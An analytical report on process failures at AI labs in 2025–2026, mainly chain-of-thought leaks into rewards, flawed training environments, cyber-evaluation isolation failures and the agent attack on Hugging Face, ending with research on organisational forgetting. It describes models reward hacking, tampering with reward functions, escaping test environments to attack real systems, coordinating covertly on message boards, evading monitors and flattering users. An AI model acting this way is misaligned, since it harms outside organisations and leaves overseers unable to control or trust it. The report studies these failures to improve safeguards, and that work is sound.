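| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another technical error let reward code read the chain of thought. | About 8% for Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The chain of thought leaked into the calculation of rewards. | At least 2.7% |

In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that the 8% came from operating computers through their graphical interfaces, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The company did not know whether the error had significantly changed how the model reasons, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, the model has to carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the attempts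 in which it reasoned at length, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may have contributed, but Mythos Preview was also more capable and learned partly from the reasoning of earlier Claude models.

The best evidence of a communication problem is the Opus 4 case, in which Anthropic had to correct its answer to METR. Redwood calls it a miscommunication and suspects that Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this kind of training. METR had asked Anthropic to let its employees see the completed checklist, which would have given anyone who knew of an error a chance to correct it.

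Redwood speculates that the later errors may have happened because many groups were building training environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for keeping the chain of thought out of all the rewards. The repeated errors are also consistent with a group of engineers who all knew the rule but overlooked the same software fault.

Both errors affected Opus 4.6, so the larger one was probably already in the code when Anthropic's staff found the smaller one. It is therefore more likely that they repaired the fault they knew about without finding the same kind of fault elsewhere than that they failed to pass on the lesson of the smaller error. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its process when it found the smaller error. It also points out that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its case that the models were safe, so these errors may not be typical of the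 care it takes with more important safeguards.

### The environment freeze

According to Anthropic's August 2026 account, by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each warning, and problems appeared faster than staff could remove or repair the environments. Anthropic traced the accidental use of the chain of thought to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments. The investigation also found other faults in code that had become untidy as it grew.

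In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. One group of teams rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the owners of individual environments tested and repaired them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before Anthropic could use it in another training run. During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in use. That figure covers a range of faults, including broken tasks, wrong settings, and opportunities for *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly, so it is not the share of environments that exposed the chain of thought.

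Anthropic also tested how flawed environments affect a model by training an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or could have exploited. In simulated tests, the trained model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a high score. It also tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed environments than normal training would, so it does not show how much a few of them matter. It does suggest that an evaluation team should know which environments the training team later withdrew, and whether the model had already learned from them.

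The new process did not catch everything. Anthropic says that in some cases human reviewers who could have acted on warnings from the automated monitors wrongly dismissed them as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company does not say why. The reviewers may have seen so many false alarms that they stopped taking warnings seriously, or they may have lacked time or known too little about the environments. Anthropic now wants stricter rules for dismissing a warning and expects reviewers to work more closely with the environments' owners. The closer work with owners suggests that they knew things the reviewers did not, although Anthropic does not say so.

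### A missing dataset and missing context

An earlier case involved missing training data. While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the models often obeyed a harmful *system prompt*, the instructions a developer gives a model at the start of an interaction. One version agreed to look for weapons-grade nuclear material on a simulated dark web. Staff investigated and found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts (*fine-tuning* is additional training on selected examples). Anthropic disclosed this in its Claude 4 system card of May 2025. It did not think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to reduce the problem.

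Apollo Research, the outside testing organisation, examined an early version that still had this weakness. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic believed that excessive obedience to harmful system prompts largely explained these results. It thought the final model behaved much like its other released models, but had no results for the final model on Apollo's tests. Apollo's warning did not apply directly to the released model, but someone who knew only that Anthropic had fixed the early version might have dismissed the warning too quickly.

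The system card does not explain why the dataset was missing. Someone may have forgotten to include it, a setting may have been wrong, or one team may have expected another to add it. The evaluators needed a record of the data that the training run had actually used. A written training plan might not have helped, because if it had listed the dataset, they would have assumed that the model had learned from it. The tests revealed the omission because its effects were severe, and an omission with milder effects might have gone unnoticed.

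Anthropic also found that an early version of the same model sometimes described a fictional company from one of Anthropic's own safety experiments. The model's training data included about 150,000 public transcripts from that experiment without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting, and the model had learned to invent the missing information. Anthropic could therefore no longer rely on tests related to the experiment for this model.

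Anthropic began adding *canary strings* to the transcripts it publishes. These are distinctive pieces of text that let software find a document and exclude it from training data. The strings may not have kept the transcripts out of training. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi writes that the company's report also covers repeated training on transcripts of this kind. Webull describes another data error from the company's report, in which Mythos 5 learned some undesirable behaviours directly when it should have learned to flag them. Anthropic reportedly found and corrected this error during training.

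### Rules that software can enforce

Better conversation or documentation would not reliably have prevented these errors, because an engineer who does not know that a reward function reads the chain of thought cannot mention it to a colleague or write it in a handoff note. A company can instead have its software report such facts and enforce some of the rules.

Anthropic now requires rewards and environments to follow an agreed *specification*, a set of requirements that the code has to satisfy. For example, a specification could allow a reward function to receive a model's final answer and actions, but not its reasoning. The training system would then block any environment that breaks this rule. The system can also automatically record each run's code version, starting checkpoint, environments and datasets, along with the information that each grader received. It could also compare the loaded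 datasets with a list of required ones, and stop if any are missing.

Redwood suggests another check for faults the specification missed. The developer takes completed episodes, changes only the chain of thought, and recalculates the rewards. If a reward changes by more than random variation would explain, the grader probably depends on the reasoning. This check can run on many episodes without anyone reading them.

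Redwood also thought that inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward functions received would probably have revealed the 8% error. This follows from a simple calculation. If a share *s* of the episodes exposes the reasoning, the chance that a random sample of *n* episodes includes at least one of them is

**1 − (1 − s)^n**

For *s* = 0.08 and *n* = 100, the chance of finding the problem is more than 99.9%. For the smaller error in Opus 4.6, where *s* was below 0.0001, it is at most 1%. According to Webull, Anthropic's new controls aim to keep such leaks below 0.1% of episodes. At 0.1%, checking 100 samples would give about a 10% chance of finding the problem, and a 95% chance would take about 3,000 samples. A quick manual inspection can therefore catch a large leak if the person inspecting the samples knows that the reasoning should not be there, but a company with a stricter target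 needs automated checks.

Unlike a written record, a check that stops a training run works even if nobody reads anything. Most of the effort goes into building and maintaining the software. Redwood estimated that a process to catch most faulty environments would take "a couple person-weeks". This estimate looks optimistic compared with Anthropic's month-long freeze, although Anthropic repaired many other things during it and Redwood had not seen the code.

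Software can record settings well, but staff still have to supply the reasons behind them and any doubts about the result.

| Subject | What software can record or check | What people still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Whether a grader received it | Whether a small leak matters for a planned test |
| Training data | Which datasets the run used | Why a dataset is required and what its absence might change |
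| Environments | Version, owner and certification | Which odd behaviour is worth watching |
| Warnings | Who dismissed a warning and when | Why that person thought it was false |
| Checkpoints | Which version the training continued from | Why the team went back to an earlier one |

Managers and engineers also have to discuss and settle a rule before software can enforce it. If Anthropic had not decided whether to keep the chain of thought out of training for Opus 4, an automatic check would have had no rule to apply. Even with a rule in place, a check can miss cases and give false confidence. In one test, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training detected about 90% of the reward hacks. It misclassified one of the others as inefficient tool use and missed another because the model's instructions had described that hack as permissible.

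Some important signs are behaviours that do not break any rule. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that had not mentioned one, and was adding many disclaimers to increase a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier checkpoint. An automatic record would show the three-day rollback, but a later evaluator would not learn from it to look out for a model that addresses an imaginary reviewer.

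Before Anthropic first let staff use Mythos Preview, monitoring during training had shown some reward hacking. This raised concern, but the company did not know how the behaviour would carry over to real use. It later said it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. Nothing in this account shows that the training team failed to tell anyone. The people who made the decision may have heard the concern and judged it too weak to justify a delay. If the training team had written down what it had seen and which behaviour would confirm the concern, the staff who first used the model would at least have known what to look for.

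## Incidents in which test conditions and warnings were not passed on

Unlike most of the training errors, some failures in testing and release involved facts that staff knew or could easily have checked. Anthropic gave its models a false description of a test, a mistake that a simple check would have caught. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also released a ChatGPT update that testers had felt uneasy about.

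### A false statement about internet access

The company Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In a *capture the flag* test, a model has to find secret information hidden in a simulated computer network. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to find out the most a model can do. The isolation of the test environment then becomes the main protection for people outside the test.

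Anthropic told its Claude models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines did have access, and in a few runs the models attacked the systems of real organisations. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs, four of them against the same organisation. In August it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic says in a later assessment that its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these. Some of Irregular's tests therefore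 had internet access by mistake as early as January, and neither company noticed until July.

Reading transcripts is a slow way to find such a fault. Only six of 141,006 runs were affected, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including any of them, by the sampling formula used for the training errors. Each affected run also contained about 10 to 34 hours of the model's work. Trying to open a connection from inside the test machine would probably have taken minutes, and it would have revealed the fault before any model used it.

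The transcripts in Anthropic's records contained warnings that nobody read in time. In all four runs that attacked the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real.

Automatic monitoring might not have solved the problem either. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's argument that it was in a simulation persuaded them too. A false sentence in a prompt can thus affect a model's reasoning and, through it, the software meant to check the model. The model's own behavior also contributed to the incident. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that clear signs that it was on the real internet should have led it to stop.

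### How the two companies explain it

Anthropic's explanation does not make clear what each company had assumed. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding, which suggests that the two companies had different ideas about the test. But it also says that neither company knew about the wrong setting, which suggests that both had the same false belief. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* differs from Anthropic's account on several other points.

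| Point | Anthropic | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Why the internet was available | A misunderstanding between the companies and a misconfiguration that neither had noticed | Somebody made access available unintentionally. |
| Number of test scenarios | Each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. | The issue came from a single scenario. |
| What the model knew about its target | The prompt set no limits on where to look. | The instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. |
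| How often it happened | Six runs, later seven | Fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations |

Both statements about the target may be true, because telling a model where its target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. The two companies may also have been referring to different versions of the instructions, since Irregular was writing about several customers. Their statements about the number of scenarios are harder to reconcile. Irregular mainly discusses one incident, in which the name of a fictional company turned out to match a real web address, and says little about the others.

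Irregular also says that some realistic tests need controlled internet access. Its tests may therefore have differed in whether they allowed such access, and nobody may have established which kind Anthropic was getting. This is a guess, because neither company has published the messages or documents in which they agreed on the setup.

Time pressure may have contributed to the mistake. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations on several models. That leaves little time for questions, and staff may assume that a new test has the same settings as the last one. Irregular does not say that haste caused the mistake.

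The company now plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup, assumptions and parameters and agreeing on them with its customers. This would help if the two companies understood the test differently, because one would probably object to the other's version. It would help much less if they shared the same false belief, because the documentation would then repeat what Anthropic had already written in its prompt.

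This is the risk *e* in the break-even rule, the chance that a record misleads its reader. The risk is especially serious in a test prompt because developers reuse the same sentence in many runs. A safer record would show how somebody had checked the claim. For "No internet access", it would include who tried to connect from the model's machine, when, and with what result. These details give the reader more to rely on than the author's belief, and the author cannot honestly supply them without doing the test.

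Critics found Irregular's own report hard to check. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* says that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. The computer scientist Alan Woodward pointed out that Irregular also gave no dates, no names of people responsible for the improvements, and no criteria by which outsiders could verify them. He noticed that Irregular had offered three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the obscurity of the real address, and the constant registration of new addresses. He argued that repeating the check before each test would directly address only the last of these. A repeated check could also catch a name that somebody had missed the first time, but only if the check itself improved. The article is less fair when it says that Irregular did not state whether it had notified the affected third parties,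 because Irregular's post says that they were notified.

The missing total matters because several developers use the same testing partner. None of them can see the others' results, so only Irregular could tell them all that they shared a fault. Anthropic informed Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI within two days (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's models had also been told, falsely, that they had no internet access. But when a reporter asked whether the problem had affected other clients, Irregular declined to answer, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

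### Anthropic's new requirements for partners

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. In August 2026, in the same post that described its freeze of training environments, it published practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic asks these partners to do the following:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
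- Look for weaknesses in the isolation beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved in principle, because models are more likely to go beyond the limits of a test when it has no proper solution.
- State in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are within the limits of the test.
- Monitor each run as it happens, with a monitor that knows those limits, and stop the run if the model breaks them.

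Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions. If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" is still a valid instruction. This change takes almost no effort, but it does not guarantee that the model will obey, so the partner still has to check the connection.

In a test by the British government's AI institute, staff deliberately allowed internet access so that models could download tools. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the models could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Everything in the prompt may have been correct, but it left out a rule that the institute's staff probably took for granted. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving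 an OpenAI model.

In its published requirements, Anthropic does not say whether a partner must send it the result of each check. If not, the person at Anthropic who writes the prompt will still rely on the partner's assurance. The requirements may also be hard to meet within a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours, because Anthropic would like partners to test the isolation "at length" before an evaluation begins. A developer that wants lengthy testing has to hand over the model earlier or accept the results later.

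### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult cybersecurity tasks. The models ran as *agents*, meaning that they used software tools to work through the tasks autonomously. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many communicated with one another, reached the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into Hugging Face's systems.

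OpenAI had tested the isolation of this environment, so the problem was not simply an unchecked assumption. Staff later saw evidence that the isolation was failing, but the tests continued. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what staff noticed.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone. |
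| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also cleared the message board. It resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7. |
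| July 19 | Another alert pointed to unusual activity connected with the same service. | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and on July 20 connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face. |

At least two groups of staff had therefore seen the message board before July 5. Yet OpenAI says that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The responders who discovered the board on June 27, only eight days earlier, worked in the same field as those leaders.

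OpenAI does not say which records existed or who opened them, so it is unclear how the information was lost. The team that noticed the board in May may have mentioned it only in conversation, or recorded it where the security staff did not look. The June responders may have written a ticket that described the board as a curiosity. A company trying to prevent a repeat would need to know what happened, because the remedy depends on whether a ticket was never written or never read.

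OpenAI also gives no reason for the advice of June 27. The nature of the test may have made the warning look less serious. A model taking a hacking test is supposed to behave like an attacker, so a security tool will often raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Irregular describes the same difficulty in monitoring its own tests. On-call staff who knew the activity came from a cybersecurity evaluation could have thought that was enough to explain the warning.

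By July 5 the security team had a specific fault to repair. It removed the login details that the agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses it had found and informed the software's manufacturer. This was a reasonable response to a security problem, but it was not enough if the problem was that the models kept looking for ways to communicate and leave the test environment. On July 8 the agents set up another message board. Daft and Lengel would call the situation equivocal, since people with different training could interpret the same events as an outage, an intrusion or misbehaviour by a model. OpenAI now says that such behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognising it can require several specialist teams.

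Two facts from outside the security team would have made the danger easier to see. One was that the model that did most of the damage had been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. Anyone who knew this had reason to expect the model to look for a replacement when the board disappeared. The other was that ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and the test's creators suspected that some tasks were impossible. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI established the 93% figure only during its investigation, but a list of the unsolved tasks could have accompanied the test from the beginning.

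OpenAI's systems also held a detailed record of what the agents were doing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and 13. No person or monitor was reading them at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. It estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

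*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *New York Times*) reports that two other employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's longer version of the article, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures. A spokesperson said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

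This part of the story relies on emails that the newspaper saw and on anonymous employees, and the executives may have had reasons that the article does not mention. If this account is accurate, neither a better record nor a better channel would have been enough, because the employees put their concern in writing and sent it to people with the authority to act, who prioritized the release date.

### New rules for escalation at OpenAI

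*Escalation* means passing a concern to someone with more authority or expertise. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and it is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its plan for safety incidents. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It will cover employees' observations as well as automatic alerts.

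The most specific change is that severe alerts now go to security and research staff at any hour, and the people who receive them may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered an alert.

On June 27 the evaluation continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to let it continue. This makes it easier for a junior engineer at night to stop an expensive experiment, because they no longer have to prove first that a strange pattern is dangerous.

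The rule still depends on people judging alerts correctly, which Anthropic's reviewers of training environments did not always do. If most of OpenAI's severe alerts are harmless, staff may get used to declaring them false within the half-hour. OpenAI could check for this by having a second person review a sample of dismissed alerts.

The 30-minute limit would also not have helped with the observation in late May, which came from an internal team and, as far as OpenAI's account shows, not from an alert. Such cases depend largely on whether staff recognise that they have seen something they should report. Three American government agencies have since suggested definitions that could help. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that they published in October 2026. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes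 significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. They define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The forbidden internet access in May would have been at least a near miss. A team with that definition could have reported the message board without first understanding its wider significance.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

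An earlier case at OpenAI involved a much vaguer warning. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained its mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

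Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had only these impressions as grounds for holding back the update. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

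Unlike the observation from May 2026, this warning had reached the people who made the decision. But the testers could not say exactly what was wrong, and OpenAI had no evaluation that could confirm their suspicion. The company's written principles for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, but nobody had turned this into a test that a model had to pass before release. Researchers at the company were working on related problems.

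Information about training might have made the doubt more precise. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a tester who knew about the new reward would have had good reason to look for flattery. The new reward should also have made the release team more careful with the user trial, because users' approval is weak evidence that a model is behaving well if it has learned to please them.

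OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a release, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. The company also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, and let some users try new models early and comment on them.

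A serious objection to giving impressions so much weight is that testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published how often this happens. If any vague doubt could stop a release, the company would rarely release anything, and testers might hesitate to mention a doubt because of the consequences. It may be more practical to let a doubt cause a short delay, so that the testers can collect examples of what bothers them, the training team can explain what changed, and somebody can design a quick test. For GPT-4o, a few dozen conversations in which a user proposed an obviously bad idea might have been enough to reveal the problem.

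### Where the information stopped

These cases differ in whether somebody recorded the information, whether it reached the people who made the decision, and whether it was true.

| Information | Recorded? | Reached those who decided? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No internet access" in the Irregular tests | Yes, in the prompts | Yes | No |
| Message board and internet access, late May 2026 | OpenAI does not say | Apparently not | Yes |
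| Message board, June 27, 2026 | OpenAI does not say | It reached the on-call staff, but apparently not the leaders on July 5. | Yes |
| Employees' emails about monitoring | Yes | Yes | OpenAI later confirmed gaps in its monitoring. |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o | OpenAI does not say | Yes | Yes, but vague |

The remedy for one case would often have failed in another. An escalation rule could not have helped with the Irregular tests before July, because nobody had noticed anything to escalate. Checking the internet connection before every test would also have been sensible at OpenAI, but its agents got around isolation that the company had already tested. The employees who sent the emails needed someone responsible for safety who could overrule the release schedule, not a form or a reporting channel. The same problem is familiar from spaceflight accidents.

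Responding to some of the warnings also took more time and money than responding to others. A connection test takes so little effort that a partner can run it every time, whether or not anyone is worried. Pausing an evaluation wastes computing time and may delay a release, so it is reasonable to require some sign of danger first, though not proof. Holding back a finished product because of an impression can cost much more, so that decision needs a person who will look into the doubt and a deadline for their answer. A company that used the same approval process for all three would probably make the connection test too slow or the decision about the product too quick.

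### What the companies' own accounts leave out

The companies that made the mistakes mostly chose what to investigate and how to describe it. On the same day in August 2026, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in its blog post that they "should have", which is an admission of fault.

First accounts can also be wrong. Anthropic initially reported three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures than to a problem with its models' alignment. After finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. The company had wanted to inform the public quickly, and a fast report corrected later is probably better than months of silence. But readers who saw only the first version would have learned too little about the models'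 part in the incidents.

Legal risk may also make companies reluctant to publish who knew what and when. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI no more than two days before the technical report appeared, and that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Anthropic had a different reason for not assigning blame. Its "blameless" reviews aim to make staff less afraid to report mistakes. Such a review can describe what each person knew without naming anyone, but Anthropic's published account does not.

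Outside reviews have helped with only some of these questions. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, nearly all from July 7 or later. OpenAI chose the date range and could remove confidential information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important except where the report notes it. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's response to the incident or see its technical report before publication. The account of what staff noticed in May and June therefore depends on OpenAI alone.

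Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. This omission is significant after the Irregular incidents because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's prompt described the test conditions correctly or set any limits.

The companies' reports have nevertheless been useful to others in the industry. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and that review led Irregular to warn OpenAI about its tests. METR has since agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents for at least eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. The employees' messages could show what Anthropic believed about the internet connection and why. Anthropic does not mention access to Irregular's staff, whose account would also be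 needed for a full explanation.

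## Evidence on staff turnover and lost knowledge

After someone leaves or changes teams, investigators and new colleagues may be unable to ask them why they dismissed a warning or why a safety filter exists. No AI company appears to have published a measurement of how much knowledge it loses this way. Researchers have tried to measure such losses in shipyards, ambulance services and software projects, but their results are less consistent than common warnings about turnover suggest.

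### How fast organisations forget

During the Second World War, American shipyards built thousands of Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, and needed less labour per ship as they gained experience. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that the knowledge gained through production quickly lost its value. One of their estimates implies that a yard kept about 75% of its knowledge from one month to the next, so a yard that stopped building would have had about 3% left after a year (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

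Knowledge in this calculation is inferred from productivity, which also changes for other reasons. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), Peter Thompson examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards. As output per worker rose there, equipment per worker also rose and quality fell, with ships becoming more likely to develop fractures that endangered their crews. Some of the apparent learning was therefore probably the effect of more equipment and lower quality. For *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson used National Archives data to account for differences between the ships. His estimates of forgetting are much smaller than the earlier ones, and there may have been none.

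*Organizational and individual learning and forgetting* uses data from inside a firm to argue similarly that researchers who cannot see what else changed may find high rates of forgetting that do not exist. An AI company could easily make the same mistake when an evaluation team finds fewer problems after two members leave. The team may have lost the departed members' skill, or the new model may have fewer problems.

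Even when an organization does lose knowledge, staff departures may not be the cause, because people who stay also forget. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated these causes using data on ambulance journeys to injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They could link each journey to individual paramedics. Earlier researchers had only company totals, so they had to assume that the experience of people who had left was as useful as that of current staff.

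Their model uses two proportions. From one period to the next, people who stay keep a share λ of the value of their experience, and the company keeps a share γ of the value of a leaver's experience. If new recruits learn as usefully as established staff, the part of the forgetting that comes from turnover is

**(λ − γ) / (1 − γ)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.9 and γ is 0.7. The company loses 30% of the value of a leaver's experience. Fading skill would have caused 10 percentage points of that loss anyway, and turnover causes the other 20, twice as much. David and Brachet found the same ratio between the two effects in their data.

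This ratio may not hold in AI development. Ambulance companies have to send the nearest crew, so they cannot save the hardest cases for their most experienced staff. An AI developer can choose who runs a difficult evaluation. David and Brachet also point out that losing experienced staff does less harm when new technology has made their experience obsolete. Skill at getting the best performance from a particular model may be of little use after two years, but it would still be useful to know why the company keeps the chain of thought out of its rewards.

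They argue that failing to record experience worsens both kinds of loss, because existing staff have nothing to refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to read. This is plausible, but the two-to-one ratio does not measure how much records help.

### Departures and software faults

In *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (2010), Audris Mockus studied a large telecommunications system at Avaya to look for a direct link between departures and mistakes. Aranda (2011) reviews the results in *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software*. Customers were more likely to report faults in code from parts of the organisation that people had recently left. An influx of newcomers had no such effect, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. Mockus's measures of organisational change explained over 20% of the variation in how prone the code was to faults,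 although the code's technical complexity mattered more. The 20% covers several kinds of change and is not the share of faults caused by departures.

The result did not hold everywhere. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby (2015), in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects*, applied a similar model to Google's Chrome browser. After controlling for the number of people who shared ownership of the code, they found that both departures and arrivals were associated with fewer faults. Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, examined five open-source projects and found that quality was worse where newcomers to the project had done more of the work.

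The companies' circumstances may explain part of the disagreement. Avaya was laying people off and experimenting with outsourcing, while Chrome was growing quickly. People who are laid off may have little time or desire to explain their code, whereas a developer who leaves a growing team probably has colleagues who can take over. Foucault and colleagues also list theories in which turnover helps, for example because the most dissatisfied people leave or newcomers bring knowledge the team lacks.

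All three studies are observational, so faulty code could also be a cause of turnover rather than a result of it. Developers may leave because the code is already bad, and managers may assign new people to the parts with the most faults. For an AI company, a raw departure rate is therefore a poor warning sign. It would be more useful to know whether people left without notice and whether anyone who remained understood their work.

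### Code that nobody left understands

Researchers can study lost knowledge more directly by looking for work whose authors have left. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Rigby, Zhu and colleagues studied Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and a project at Avaya. They counted a source file as abandoned once people who had left the project were the last to edit at least 90% of its lines. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (2017), Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on Chromium and seven other projects.

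| Files abandoned per quarter | Avaya | Chromium, original study | Chromium, repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 130 | 132 | 194 |
| Mean | 209 | 194 | 268 |
| Level reached in the worst 5% of quarters | 642 | 444 | 682 |
| Average in those quarters | 797 | 709 | 700 |

Losses were modest in a typical quarter, but the worst quarters averaged 3.8 times the overall mean at Avaya and 2.6 times in the repeat study of Chromium. Nassif and Robillard found a similar pattern in all the projects they studied, with even more extreme losses in some. Abandoned files also tended to remain in the software for a long time.

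The figures for bad quarters are less reliable than they look. Rigby and colleagues had only eight quarters of data from Avaya and 17 from Chromium, too few to observe the worst 5% directly, so they estimated it from a smooth curve. They also assumed that only the last person to edit a line understands it. Nassif and Robillard call this a strong assumption, though they think the 90% threshold limits its effect. The method would treat a colleague who had reviewed every change to a file as knowing nothing about it, and would count a developer as gone even if they had only moved to another team in the same building.

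Wilson (2021), whose review is also called *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, has similar reservations about the measure but knows of no better one. He points out that 81% of the developers who took over the abandoned files at Avaya had at least a year's experience, as did 54% at Chrome. Newcomers in their first quarter adopted only 16% of the files at Chrome. So even if a company hires a replacement for an engineer who leaves, much of the old work will go to colleagues who already have their own.

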